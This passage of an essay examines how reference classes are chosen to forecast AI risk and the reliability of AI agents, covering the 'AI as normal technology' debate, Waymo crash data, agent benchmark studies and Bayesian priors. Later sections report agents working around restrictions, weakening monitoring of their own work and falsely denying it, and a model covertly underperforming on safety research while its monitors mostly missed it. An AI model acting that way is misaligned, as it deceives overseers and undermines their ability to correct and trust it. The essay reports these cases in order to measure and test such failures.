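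Having more cases doesn't make up for a poor match, as the bus company found with its 10,000 bus-years of diesel records. This is a problem for defenders of the broad class, who reply that the most advanced AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can know which narrower class it belongs to, and we should use the class with the most cases.

The claim drawn from the broad class, that technology is good on balance, is also about averages, while people who fear AI are mostly talking about the worst outcomes. Someone can accept that technology has a good average record, believe that AI has a 90% chance of bringing enormous benefits, and still think a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high.

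### Exempting AI from every class

A disputant can also reject every comparison on the grounds that AI is unlike anything before it. AgentMa (2026) argues in *But AI is Different* that most of the case for extinction risk depends on this premise. In one of the essay's examples, a skeptic says that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they can control AI. The reply is that slaves had broadly human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligent system would be more alien and more capable.

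AgentMa calls the premise "self-sealing" and describes three ways in which people protect it:

- They say that the real subject is superintelligence, which lies outside any sample.
- They assume that enough intelligence will get around any obstacle.
- They describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument needs.

If no observation could count against the premise, well-informed people can look at the same facts and still disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

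A commenter named Vivek S replied that the value of history depends on the question. Past technologies are a fairly good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all intellectual work, because the mechanism by which AI could do that is much clearer than it ever was for electricity or television. Another commenter on *But AI is Different*, Luci, who says it is an autonomous AI agent, pointed out that if we know too little to say that AI differs from past cases, as AgentMa objects, we also know too little to say that it resembles them. Luci concludes that we should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty about a possible catastrophe is a reason for caution.

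The charge is fair against someone who says only that AI is different, but much weaker against someone who names the difference and explains why it matters. The reply about slaves names one, which we can examine by asking whether AI systems have broadly human goals and how much power people are giving them. AgentMa also claims that philosophical arguments of this kind predict badly, but doesn't count how many have done so. The main example is a quotation about the factions of the Russian Revolution, none of which anticipated what later mattered for economic growth. This is one case, and AgentMa presumably chose it because the factions were wrong.

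### Reference class tennis

If one person compares AI to electricity and another compares it to a new intelligent species, they can argue indefinitely, each answering the other's class with their own. Yudkowsky calls this reference class tennis and gives three signs of it. The first is that everyone has a different favorite class. The second is that AI differs more from the members of a class than they differ from one another, which is his test for an analogy. The third is that the speaker uses the class to shut down discussion, saying that it always happens this way and there is no need to look at the details.

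His early example is from Plato's *Phaedo*, in which Socrates argues that opposites come from each other, as sleep comes from waking and waking from sleep. Since life and death are also opposites, Socrates concludes that the living must come from the dead, and that our souls must exist somewhere in between. More examples of sleeping and waking wouldn't strengthen this argument, because the question is whether death works like sleep.

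Yudkowsky would rather describe a particular AI design and discuss how it would behave. One critic answered that this is still reference class tennis, because it puts AI in the class of subjects that people understand best by studying the details and ignoring the record of similar cases, and that class might have a bad record itself. The critic also noted that Yudkowsky's definition of the term assumes the argument is faulty, so accusing someone of playing reference class tennis is close to merely saying that they are wrong. Naming the fault is more useful. For example, if AI is too unlike the members of the class, the accuser should be able to name a difference that would change the outcome.

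### The argument over "outside view"

People can also shut down a discussion by calling their own position the outside view, which suggests that forecasting research supports it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once advised people to use the outside view much more. In 2021 he changed his mind. Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists things he had heard people call by that name. Reference class forecasting is one. The others include:

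- extending a trend
- averaging several methods by intuition
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts or markets
- distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction

He made a similar list for "inside view", and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive is on both.

Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class. When someone tells him that something is unlikely on the outside view, he asks what they mean. Sometimes they have a class and a dataset, and sometimes the idea only seems weird to them. He mainly worries that the evidence for reference classes leads people to trust other methods called "outside view", which the same experiments didn't test. He says each of these methods has its place, but he wants people to permanently stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead.

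A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought this advice much too strong, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and we don't give up those words. The reviewer said that the point of tabooing a word is to think about what it stands for, after which one can use it again. The reviewer would have told people to consider what they mean by "outside view" and to ask others the same. Kokotajlo called this version very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter still uses both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either has science behind it.

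They disagree about vocabulary, but all of them would ask someone who invokes the outside view to name the class and say roughly how many cases it has. If the speaker can't do both, the experiments on comparison classes don't support the claim.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-developed recent dispute of this kind began in April 2025, when the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will change society over decades, not that it is unimportant.

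Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similarity in the path from an invention to its effects. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to adopt it, and organizations have to rearrange themselves around it. Electric generators brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Of about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, most use statistical techniques that are decades old. When one company sold hospitals a more complex model for detecting sepsis, the model missed two thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in testing partly because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

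They also expect market forces to punish unreliable AI. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its license, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. These are only a few companies, in an industry where crashes make the news and regulators can take a car off the road. A refund agent that wrongly turns down honest customers may cost its owner much less, since many of them will simply give up. (Narayanan and Kapoor themselves present social media as an industry in which things went differently.)

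The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes these comparisons. The group is known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI soon begins to improve itself and becomes far more capable than people. Its members say that a hospital has to buy a sepsis model, install it and train doctors to use it, while a doctor can just open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They think people use language models much as a lawyer uses a paralegal or a politician uses a staffer, and that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, will set the pace of adoption.

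Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such figures mix serious uses with trivial ones, such as transcribing dictated notes. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Better surveys could settle this disagreement, which makes it more useful than the one over electricity and paralegals.

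Scharfman (2026), in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to using earlier technologies as the reference class for AI. She argues that they gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI does some of the thinking, so electricity's record may not apply to it. She grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about how slowly institutions adopt AI, but says this is evidence about institutions rather than about AI. She also thinks the argument from continuity proves too much, because people in any period could have used it to conclude that no change could be bigger than the ones they had already seen.

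Scharfman offers her own precedent, chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later. He then argued for years that a person working with a computer would beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 adding a person no longer helped. Scharfman sees the same mistake in Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI won't be much more capable than people who use AI.

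They had expected this comparison. They say that computers win at chess because of speed, which matters in few real tasks, and that in many other tasks people are already close to the limit of what anyone could do. They predicted, for example, that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scharfman replies that predicting the shapes of proteins isn't a matter of speed, and AI raised accuracy there from about 40% to about 90%. On forecasting, she cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters, and projected that they would catch up by mid-2027. Progress has been faster than that in at least one comparison. On questions that Metaculus asked between May and August 2026, ten professional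 forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie. A tie is consistent with the prediction about forecasting, but the bots wouldn't have to improve much more to refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their claim is about causes: AI does good or harm when people deploy it, many steps separate a new capability from its effects, and people can intervene at each step. They deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They think their claim would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because most of the limits on its power lie outside the system, but they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*.

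A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on any precedent. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They place many heads of AI companies among those who take only the potential seriously, and defenders of existing institutions among those who take only the bottlenecks seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress toward AI that automates AI research, though in their first tests expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by AI agents. They still think that human and organizational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, unless someone finds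 a faster way to test drugs.

| Who | Closest comparison | Similarity that is supposed to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Electricity and the internet | Organizations have to change before the technology has much effect |
| AI Futures Project | A paralegal or a staffer | People can give it work without waiting for their institution |
| Scharfman | Chess computers | It does the thinking itself and can pass the best people |
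| Kapoor and colleagues | General-purpose technologies | Bottlenecks outside the technology set the pace |

These similarities can all be real, because they bear on different outcomes. Electricity is evidence about how fast organizations change, and chess is evidence about whether machines stop improving at the human level. None of the comparisons gives an error rate, so a retailer could accept all four and still not know how often its agent will misread an email.

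### When careful forecasters disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, suggests that careless or dishonest choices of comparison don't fully explain why people disagree about AI. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Months of discussion changed few minds. The estimates are dated, since they were made before the release of ChatGPT, but the failure to converge is still informative.

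The Forecasting Research Institute followed this up with 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds, but they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. The groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including but not limited to extinction. The concerned group put it at 40% and the skeptical group at 30%. Much of the disagreement was about how fast the world can change, and the skeptics tended to start from the fact that it usually changes slowly.

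That starting point is itself a reasonable reference class, so we can't infer from an extreme estimate that someone chose their class unfairly. We have to look at the choice itself.

### A procedure for detecting a biased choice

1. Write down the rule that decides which cases belong to the class, without mentioning how they turned out.
2. List everything the rule admits, including cases that the disputant left out.
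3. Imagine that the outcomes had been the opposite, and ask whether the disputant would still accept the rule.
4. Ask an opponent for the closest class that points the other way, and compare the two for mechanism, conditions, numbers and subgroups.

We can try this on LeCun's optimistic argument from writing and trains. The rule might be "new technologies that people warned would do great harm". That covers his examples, but also airships, leaded gasoline and chemical weapons. If early train passengers really had suffocated, LeCun would have dropped trains from his list, because the list was meant to illustrate mistaken fears. So the argument fails the third step. For the fourth, an opponent might offer leaded gasoline, which became very widely used before governments acted on the harm it did. The argument therefore shows only that some warnings are wrong, which nobody disputes. Someone could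 learn more by taking a random sample of warnings from old newspapers and counting how many came true.

Scharfman's chess story supports a more pessimistic conclusion, that we shouldn't rely on AI staying within human limits. Its rule for choosing cases might be "tasks at which experts said no machine would ever beat the best people". Because of the word "ever", such a prediction can only be settled by a machine winning, so every settled prediction counts against the skeptics. If Kasparov had won the 1997 rematch, people would have said the question was still open, and chess would have joined the list of failed predictions whenever a machine finally won.

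Adding a time limit fixes this. Levy was right about the ten years after 1968 but wrong about the score in 1996. An opponent can then offer predictions that machines would soon match people. The organizers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth hoped that ten people could make significant progress toward human-level AI in two months, and self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. With dates attached, the record is mixed. The comparison still holds up better than LeCun's, because machines did eventually surpass the best human players. That is evidence against a general ceiling at the human level, at least for tasks with a clear score. It isn't evidence that people will lose control of AI, for which Scharfman has other arguments.

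A biased choice of class doesn't make the conclusion false. AI may turn out to be as safe as trains, and the manager who remembers only the kiosk may be right about the refund agent. If we find that someone chose a class for its outcome, we should go back to what we believed before we heard the argument. We shouldn't move toward the opposite conclusion, with one small exception. A company that sells refund agents has an incentive to find the most favorable class that fits, and probably knows the field well. If the best class it can offer is payment software, that is weak evidence that no more favorable class fits.

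## Using AI's own record

People borrow reference classes because they have to predict how an AI system will perform before they have seen much of its work. Once the system has been working for a while, its own results are usually a better reference class than kiosks, payment software or clerks. The refund agent's past decisions come from the same mechanisms as its future ones, so they automatically pass the first test of fit, but they can still fail the tests on conditions and numbers.

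The conditions change most when a company removes a human reviewer. If clerks must approve each refund the agent proposes during a pilot, a record of almost no wrong payments reflects the clerks' checking as well as the agent's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a person checks the output before it takes effect. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. So before the retailer lets the agent pay customers directly, it should count all the errors in the agent's proposals, including the ones the clerks caught.

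The agent's own record will soon replace borrowed reference classes as the source of numerical estimates for common failures, such as misread emails, but not for rare ones, such as a very large payment to a fraudster.

### Driverless cars

Among AI systems that act without a person in control, driverless cars have the best public record. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. On its safety data page, Waymo compares them with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

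| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

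These are rates, and raw counts can move in the opposite direction. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, has checked the comparison independently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that Waymo had to report almost any contact, while more than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. So they read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of the 372 crashes Waymo's driverless cars had on public roads, 64 met that standard, including doubtful cases.

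The choice of human benchmark can change the result a great deal:

| Comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes, same cities, surface streets | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes, same cities, surface streets | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% fewer |
| Reportable crashes, against all roads in the US | 1.28 | 3.3 | 61% fewer |
| Every crash Waymo reported, against what people told the police | 7.4 | 4.06 | 83% more |

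The first two results are from Teoh and colleagues. The third compares their Waymo rate with a national figure that Waymo gives, and the fourth uses all 372 crashes. That last comparison is unfair, but anyone who took both numbers from official sources without checking the definitions could make it. The national figure can mislead in a similar way. The US has 3.3 crashed *vehicles* per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Someone who compared the rate for Waymo's cars with the 1.9 would find it only about a third lower.

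The advantage is larger for injuries than for all crashes in more than one study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 7.1 million Waymo miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes but 55% fewer police-reported ones. Part of the reason is that driverless cars often carry nobody who could be hurt. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias but also a possible public benefit, if robotaxis don't add much traffic. Waymo replies that airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

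San Francisco shows how much depends on which streets we compare. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts its figure upward because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes, which would explain a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. With its own benchmark, Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. With the other, it has 76% fewer. (The two also cover different years and count injuries differently.)

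The IIHS study found 76% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that the researchers called the sample small. The San Francisco figure may partly reflect differences in which crashes count as reportable, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

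### The average driver or a good one

Another objection is that the article's title compares driverless cars with people in general. The president of IIHS says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A careful driver deciding whether to take a driverless taxi might want to know how it compares with other careful drivers.

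*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described the search for such a benchmark, which it called a "nominal safe driver". When Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions, it compares the software with an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. But nobody can calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare the car either with how people actually drive, which is the usual benchmark, or with how well a person could drive, which is stricter.

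We can still estimate how much the stricter benchmark might matter. Suppose that drunk, drowsy and distracted driving makes up 10% of miles but causes half of all injury crashes (these shares are invented). The remaining drivers would have 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%, of the average crash rate, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 81% to about 66%. The advantage would disappear only if that 10% of miles accounted for about 83% of injury crashes. A milder version of this test uses insurance data. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than drivers in general and 86% fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety features.

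Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets it covers, and the choice of benchmark mainly affects the size of the gap. The record is not yet enough for a conclusion about deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six per 271 million miles. A system with the same rate would have three or fewer over that distance about 15% of the time, so even half the expected number would not establish that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower.

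Teoh and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to cities where Waymo hasn't driven yet, or to other companies. Most rivals publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them. Waymo's current cities get very little snow, and its published comparison leaves out freeways. Its record is therefore weak evidence about how safe a driverless taxi would be on a snowy freeway, just as the mild-winter records were weak evidence for the bus company.

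### What repeated tests of agents show

AI agents have no equivalent of these mileage records. The refund agent's owner can keep its own log, but Pan and colleagues say there is no shared collection of field data that links agents' failures to how much people used them and under what conditions. The broadest evidence therefore comes from tests, and Rabanser and colleagues ran one of the most thorough sets. They divide reliability into four dimensions:

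- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or the data arrive in a different format.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident about the tasks it gets right.
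- *Safety* is how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The 165 tasks they used from GAIA require an assistant to search the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Its airline tasks are quite close to the retailer's case, since the agent changes bookings and issues refunds under a written policy. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. In separate runs, the team reworded the instructions, changed data formats, or gave tool calls a 20% chance of a fault.

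If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that approves a valid refund on three of five attempts has p = 0.6 and scores 0.2², or 0.04. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with five it scores 1.

An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the formula measures repeatability and ignores whether the result is right. Take two agents that each succeed 60% of the time. One always solves the same 60 tasks in a hundred and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other solves every task on exactly three of five attempts and scores 0.04. The retailer could give the first agent's 40 difficult tasks to clerks, but it couldn't do the same with the second agent, whose failures might fall anywhere. (Five runs are few enough to flatter an erratic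 agent. One that in effect tossed a coin each time would average 0.2, because some tasks would come out four or five times the same way by luck.)

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. The overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

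The parts moved quite differently:

| Measure | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Match between confidence and success rate | Clearly better, especially in Claude models |
| Following rules | Far fewer violations |
| Same outcome on repeated attempts | Little improvement, still low |
| Telling likely successes from likely failures | Somewhat better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Coping with reworded requests | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
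| Coping with tool faults and new formats | Already high for most models |

The most common rule violation in the customer service tests was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Agents also remained overconfident on those tasks, and most models' confidence scores did not help identify wrong answers. If the retailer planned to let the agent handle requests when it is confident and send the rest to a clerk, that plan might therefore fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

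If reliability means the chance of doing the job without a defined failure, then average accuracy over repeated attempts estimates it under the conditions of the test. Accuracy rose in this study, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that agents fail as often as they did two years earlier. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measure a different property, which is how an agent behaves at a given level of accuracy. They accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent. But they reply to people who think capable models will automatically be reliable that no current agent is close to perfect, and that two equally accurate agents can be very different to work with.

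The study also has practical limits. It used one software setup per benchmark, and another might change the results. A language model judged the rule violations. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by roughly 15 points either way. The researchers switched off one source of randomness where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. They also didn't test deliberate attacks.

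The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, so the results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Later measurements are narrower. Vaid's experiments in November included newer models but measured whether agents copy cheating and didn't repeat the study's tests.

### When a new version inherits the record

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software releases. The company pools them because each release alone would have too few crashes to analyze, and adds that recent releases count for more because the fleet has grown. Some evidence suggests that pooling does little harm here. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% with earlier estimates of 64% and 55%, and conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety as its technology and territory have changed. But a pooled rate can hide a bad release. If ten releases drive the same distance, and nine have one failure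 per million miles while the other has five, the pooled rate is 1.4. Waymo evaluates each new release separately before deploying it, rather than relying on the pooled record.

With language models, a shared name or developer is weak evidence that two versions belong in the same reference class. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 had some of the most accurate confidence scores in Rabanser and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared less than five months later and was the only one of the 15 models that consistently underestimated how well it had done. A company that had tuned its rules for when to pass work to a clerk using Opus 4.5 would have had to tune them again for Opus 4.7.

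Asking about one kind of failure at a time is more useful. An earlier version belongs in the class if the change is unlikely to affect how that failure happens, and if a side-by-side test finds that both versions fail in that way at similar rates. A new greeting probably won't affect how often the refund agent gets an amount wrong, but a new underlying model might.

The side-by-side test has to be large enough. Suppose the old agent erred on 2% of requests and the retailer tries the new one on 500. If the error rate hasn't changed, the retailer should see about 10 errors, and anything from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable. But if the new agent's true rate is 3%, the count would still fall in that range about three times in four, and the retailer would wrongly conclude that the versions match and carry over the old record. With 5,000 requests, it would expect 100 errors at a 2% rate and 150 at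 3%, and would almost certainly notice the difference.

An agent may change in ways that don't look like a new version, such as storing notes about past customers for later use or modifying its own instructions. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change that a system makes to itself as a repair, with a version number, an independent test and a comparison of failures before and after. They warn that a change can damage an older skill, and that a higher test score may come from exploiting the test.

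### Incidents without exposure

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own agents doing things nobody had intended. Fortune reported that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Later that month OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own work. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

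These disclosures are good evidence about kinds of failure. They show that agents sometimes go around an obstacle when they should report it, read an instruction as granting more permission than it did, or misreport what they have done. A kiosk or a payment program couldn't fail in these ways, so the retailer wouldn't have learned from its older systems to test for them. The disclosures also refute the claim that such failures happen only in thought experiments.

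They don't tell us how often these failures happen. The same 19 cases would mean very different things depending on how much comparable work the agents had done:

| Comparable tasks (invented) | Rate implied by 19 cases |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 10 million | 1 in 530,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 53 million |

To choose a row, we would need to know how many tasks or tool calls each model version carried out in the same period with enough access to cause this kind of incident. An agent without an internet connection can't act on a real website, so its tasks don't belong in the total. We would also need to know how many incidents the company missed. If its monitors catch one in ten, every rate in the table is ten times too low. A company could estimate this by planting violations in its logs and counting how many the monitors find. One of Anthropic's July cases took about two months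 to come to light, so a count for recent months is probably incomplete.

The most informative denominator for agents that go around restrictions might be the number of times a restriction blocked an agent's task. If this happened 400 times and agents went around the restriction 19 times, they did so in about 5% of cases, even if such incidents are very rare per task. As with the Patriot's shootdowns, the right denominator depends on the question. The retailer's spending limit will block the agent fairly often, so the rate per blocked task would be the rate to ask a vendor for.

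Incident rates also depend on the conditions in which the AI was used. Pan and colleagues note that some incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests for which the developers had reduced or disabled ordinary safeguards, so the rate in such tests could be much higher than in customers' use. Exposure also changes after an incident. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so a drop in cases afterward wouldn't by itself show that its models had improved.

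In a statement about the IIHS study, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, the head of an association of state road safety officials says people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". That is sound advice about Waymo because that data is available. Until developers publish equivalent data for agents, neither the people who cite the incidents nor those who dismiss them can show how often agents fail.

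### Whether today's models predict tomorrow's

Even with a complete record of current models, we would not know how far it applies to more capable ones. One reason to use it is that developers make each new model largely by extending the methods they used for the last, and people give it many of the same jobs. Trends across models can also inform a forecast. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, each company's most capable models followed the rules best, while consistency hardly changed. It is therefore reasonable to expect the next model to break fewer rules in similar tests but still give different answers on different days. Waymo's steady record shows that a system can change a great deal over several years without losing its advantage.

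However, new abilities can bring failures that earlier models were too weak to produce. The retailer can get some warning by counting the prohibited actions an agent attempts as well as those it completes. Suppose the retailer finds in its logs that an old agent tried 30 times to issue a refund above its limit, and ordinary software blocked every attempt. Counting only outcomes would make this poor record look perfect, and a successor that found a way past the software would turn such attempts into losses.

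New uses weaken the forecast too. When a model makes fewer mistakes, people tend to give it harder work and check it less. If the refund agent's error rate halves and the company responds by letting it handle refunds ten times as large, the expected loss per request rises fivefold. The company could forecast the error rate correctly and still misjudge its losses.

A third difficulty is that a model's behavior can depend on the task's apparent purpose. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI says that an open refusal would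 arguably have been right for many such tasks, including teaching models to evade monitors. Its monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

This finding is a problem for the argument from continuity. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so its record would not have pointed to one. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a standard stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, so familiar methods evidently produced a new behavior. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The finding also shows that a model's record in one use can fail to carry over to another, because a good score on ordinary coding would have overstated how well Astra did the safety work.

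OpenAI's finding about Astra still covers only one model and one area of work, and it doesn't show that a refund agent would do anything similar. An agent told to refuse refunds to customers with sympathetic stories might doubt that the policy is fair and quietly apply it badly. The retailer could check for this by giving the agent matched requests that differ only in the story or the stated purpose, and comparing the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Astra's, it would need about 490 graded items under each description. OpenAI found its gap with this kind of comparison, so dependence on context is more a reason to widen the tests than to give up on them.

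We can measure how well one model predicts the next by using successions of systems, the reference class that claims about future models call for. Suppose five successive models had error rates of 6%, 4%, 3.5%, 2% and 2.2% on the same requests (again, invented). Dividing each rate by the one before gives 0.67, 0.88, 0.57 and 1.1. If the next change falls in the same range, the sixth model will have an error rate between about 1.3% and 2.4%. Four changes are a small sample, however. If the next change is drawn from the same mix as the others, there is one chance in five that it will be worse than any of them, and one in five that it will be better. The retailer should therefore give that range only about a 60% chance of being right. The method also works only for failures that someone measured in every earlier model. Before Astra, nobody following OpenAI's models this way would have had figures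 on work that gets worse when the model doubts its purpose.

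## Combining several classes into one estimate

The retailer needs one failure rate for its budget, but it has three reference classes and can also test the agent. Suppose automated systems have failed on 1% of requests, clerks on 0.1% and mature software on 0.001%. These numbers and the test results below are invented. The retailer can turn each class into a prior for the agent's failure rate, update each prior on the test results, and shift weight toward the classes whose priors best predicted those results.

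### Turning a class into a prior

To turn a failure rate into a prior, we also have to decide how firmly to hold it. A common tool for this is the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each failure rate between 0% and 100% is. Two numbers set the shape of Beta(*a*, *b*), and we can read them roughly as *a* failures and *b* successes already seen, so the average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). To update the distribution, we add new failures to *a* and new successes to *b*.

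For the agent's failure rate, we can use a prior of Beta(1, 99) based on automation, Beta(1, 999) based on clerks, and Beta(1, 99999) based on software. Their means are 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%. Suppose the agent then fails 2 of 1,000 test requests. Updating the automation prior gives Beta(3, 1097), which has a mean of 3/1,100, or 0.27%. The estimate based on clerks becomes 3/2,000, or 0.15%, and the one based on software becomes 3/101,000, or 0.003%.

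The estimates from automation and clerks used to differ tenfold and now differ by less than a factor of two. The software estimate has tripled but is still far below the observed 0.2%, because Beta(1, 99999) counts as much as 100,000 earlier runs. Giving this prior so much weight is questionable, since payment software fits the agent worst of the three classes. Beta(0.01, 999.99) has the same average but counts as only 1,000 runs, and the same two failures would raise its estimate to 0.1%. Similarly, a stronger prior for automation, Beta(10, 990), would give 0.6% instead of 0.27%. Anyone who reports a prior should therefore give both of its parameters, not only its average.

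### Letting the data weigh the classes

The test is also evidence about which class to rely on. At a rate of 1% we would expect ten failures in 1,000 requests, at 0.1% we would expect one, and at 0.001% we would almost certainly see none. To use this, we multiply each class's weight by the probability that its prior gave to the actual result, then rescale so that the weights add up to 1:

new weight of class i = wᵢmᵢ / (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃)

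Here w is the old weight and m is the probability of exactly 2 failures in 1,000 under that class's prior. For a prior of the form Beta(1, b),

m = 999,000 × b / ((b + 998)(b + 999)(b + 1,000))

If the three classes start with equal weights, we get:

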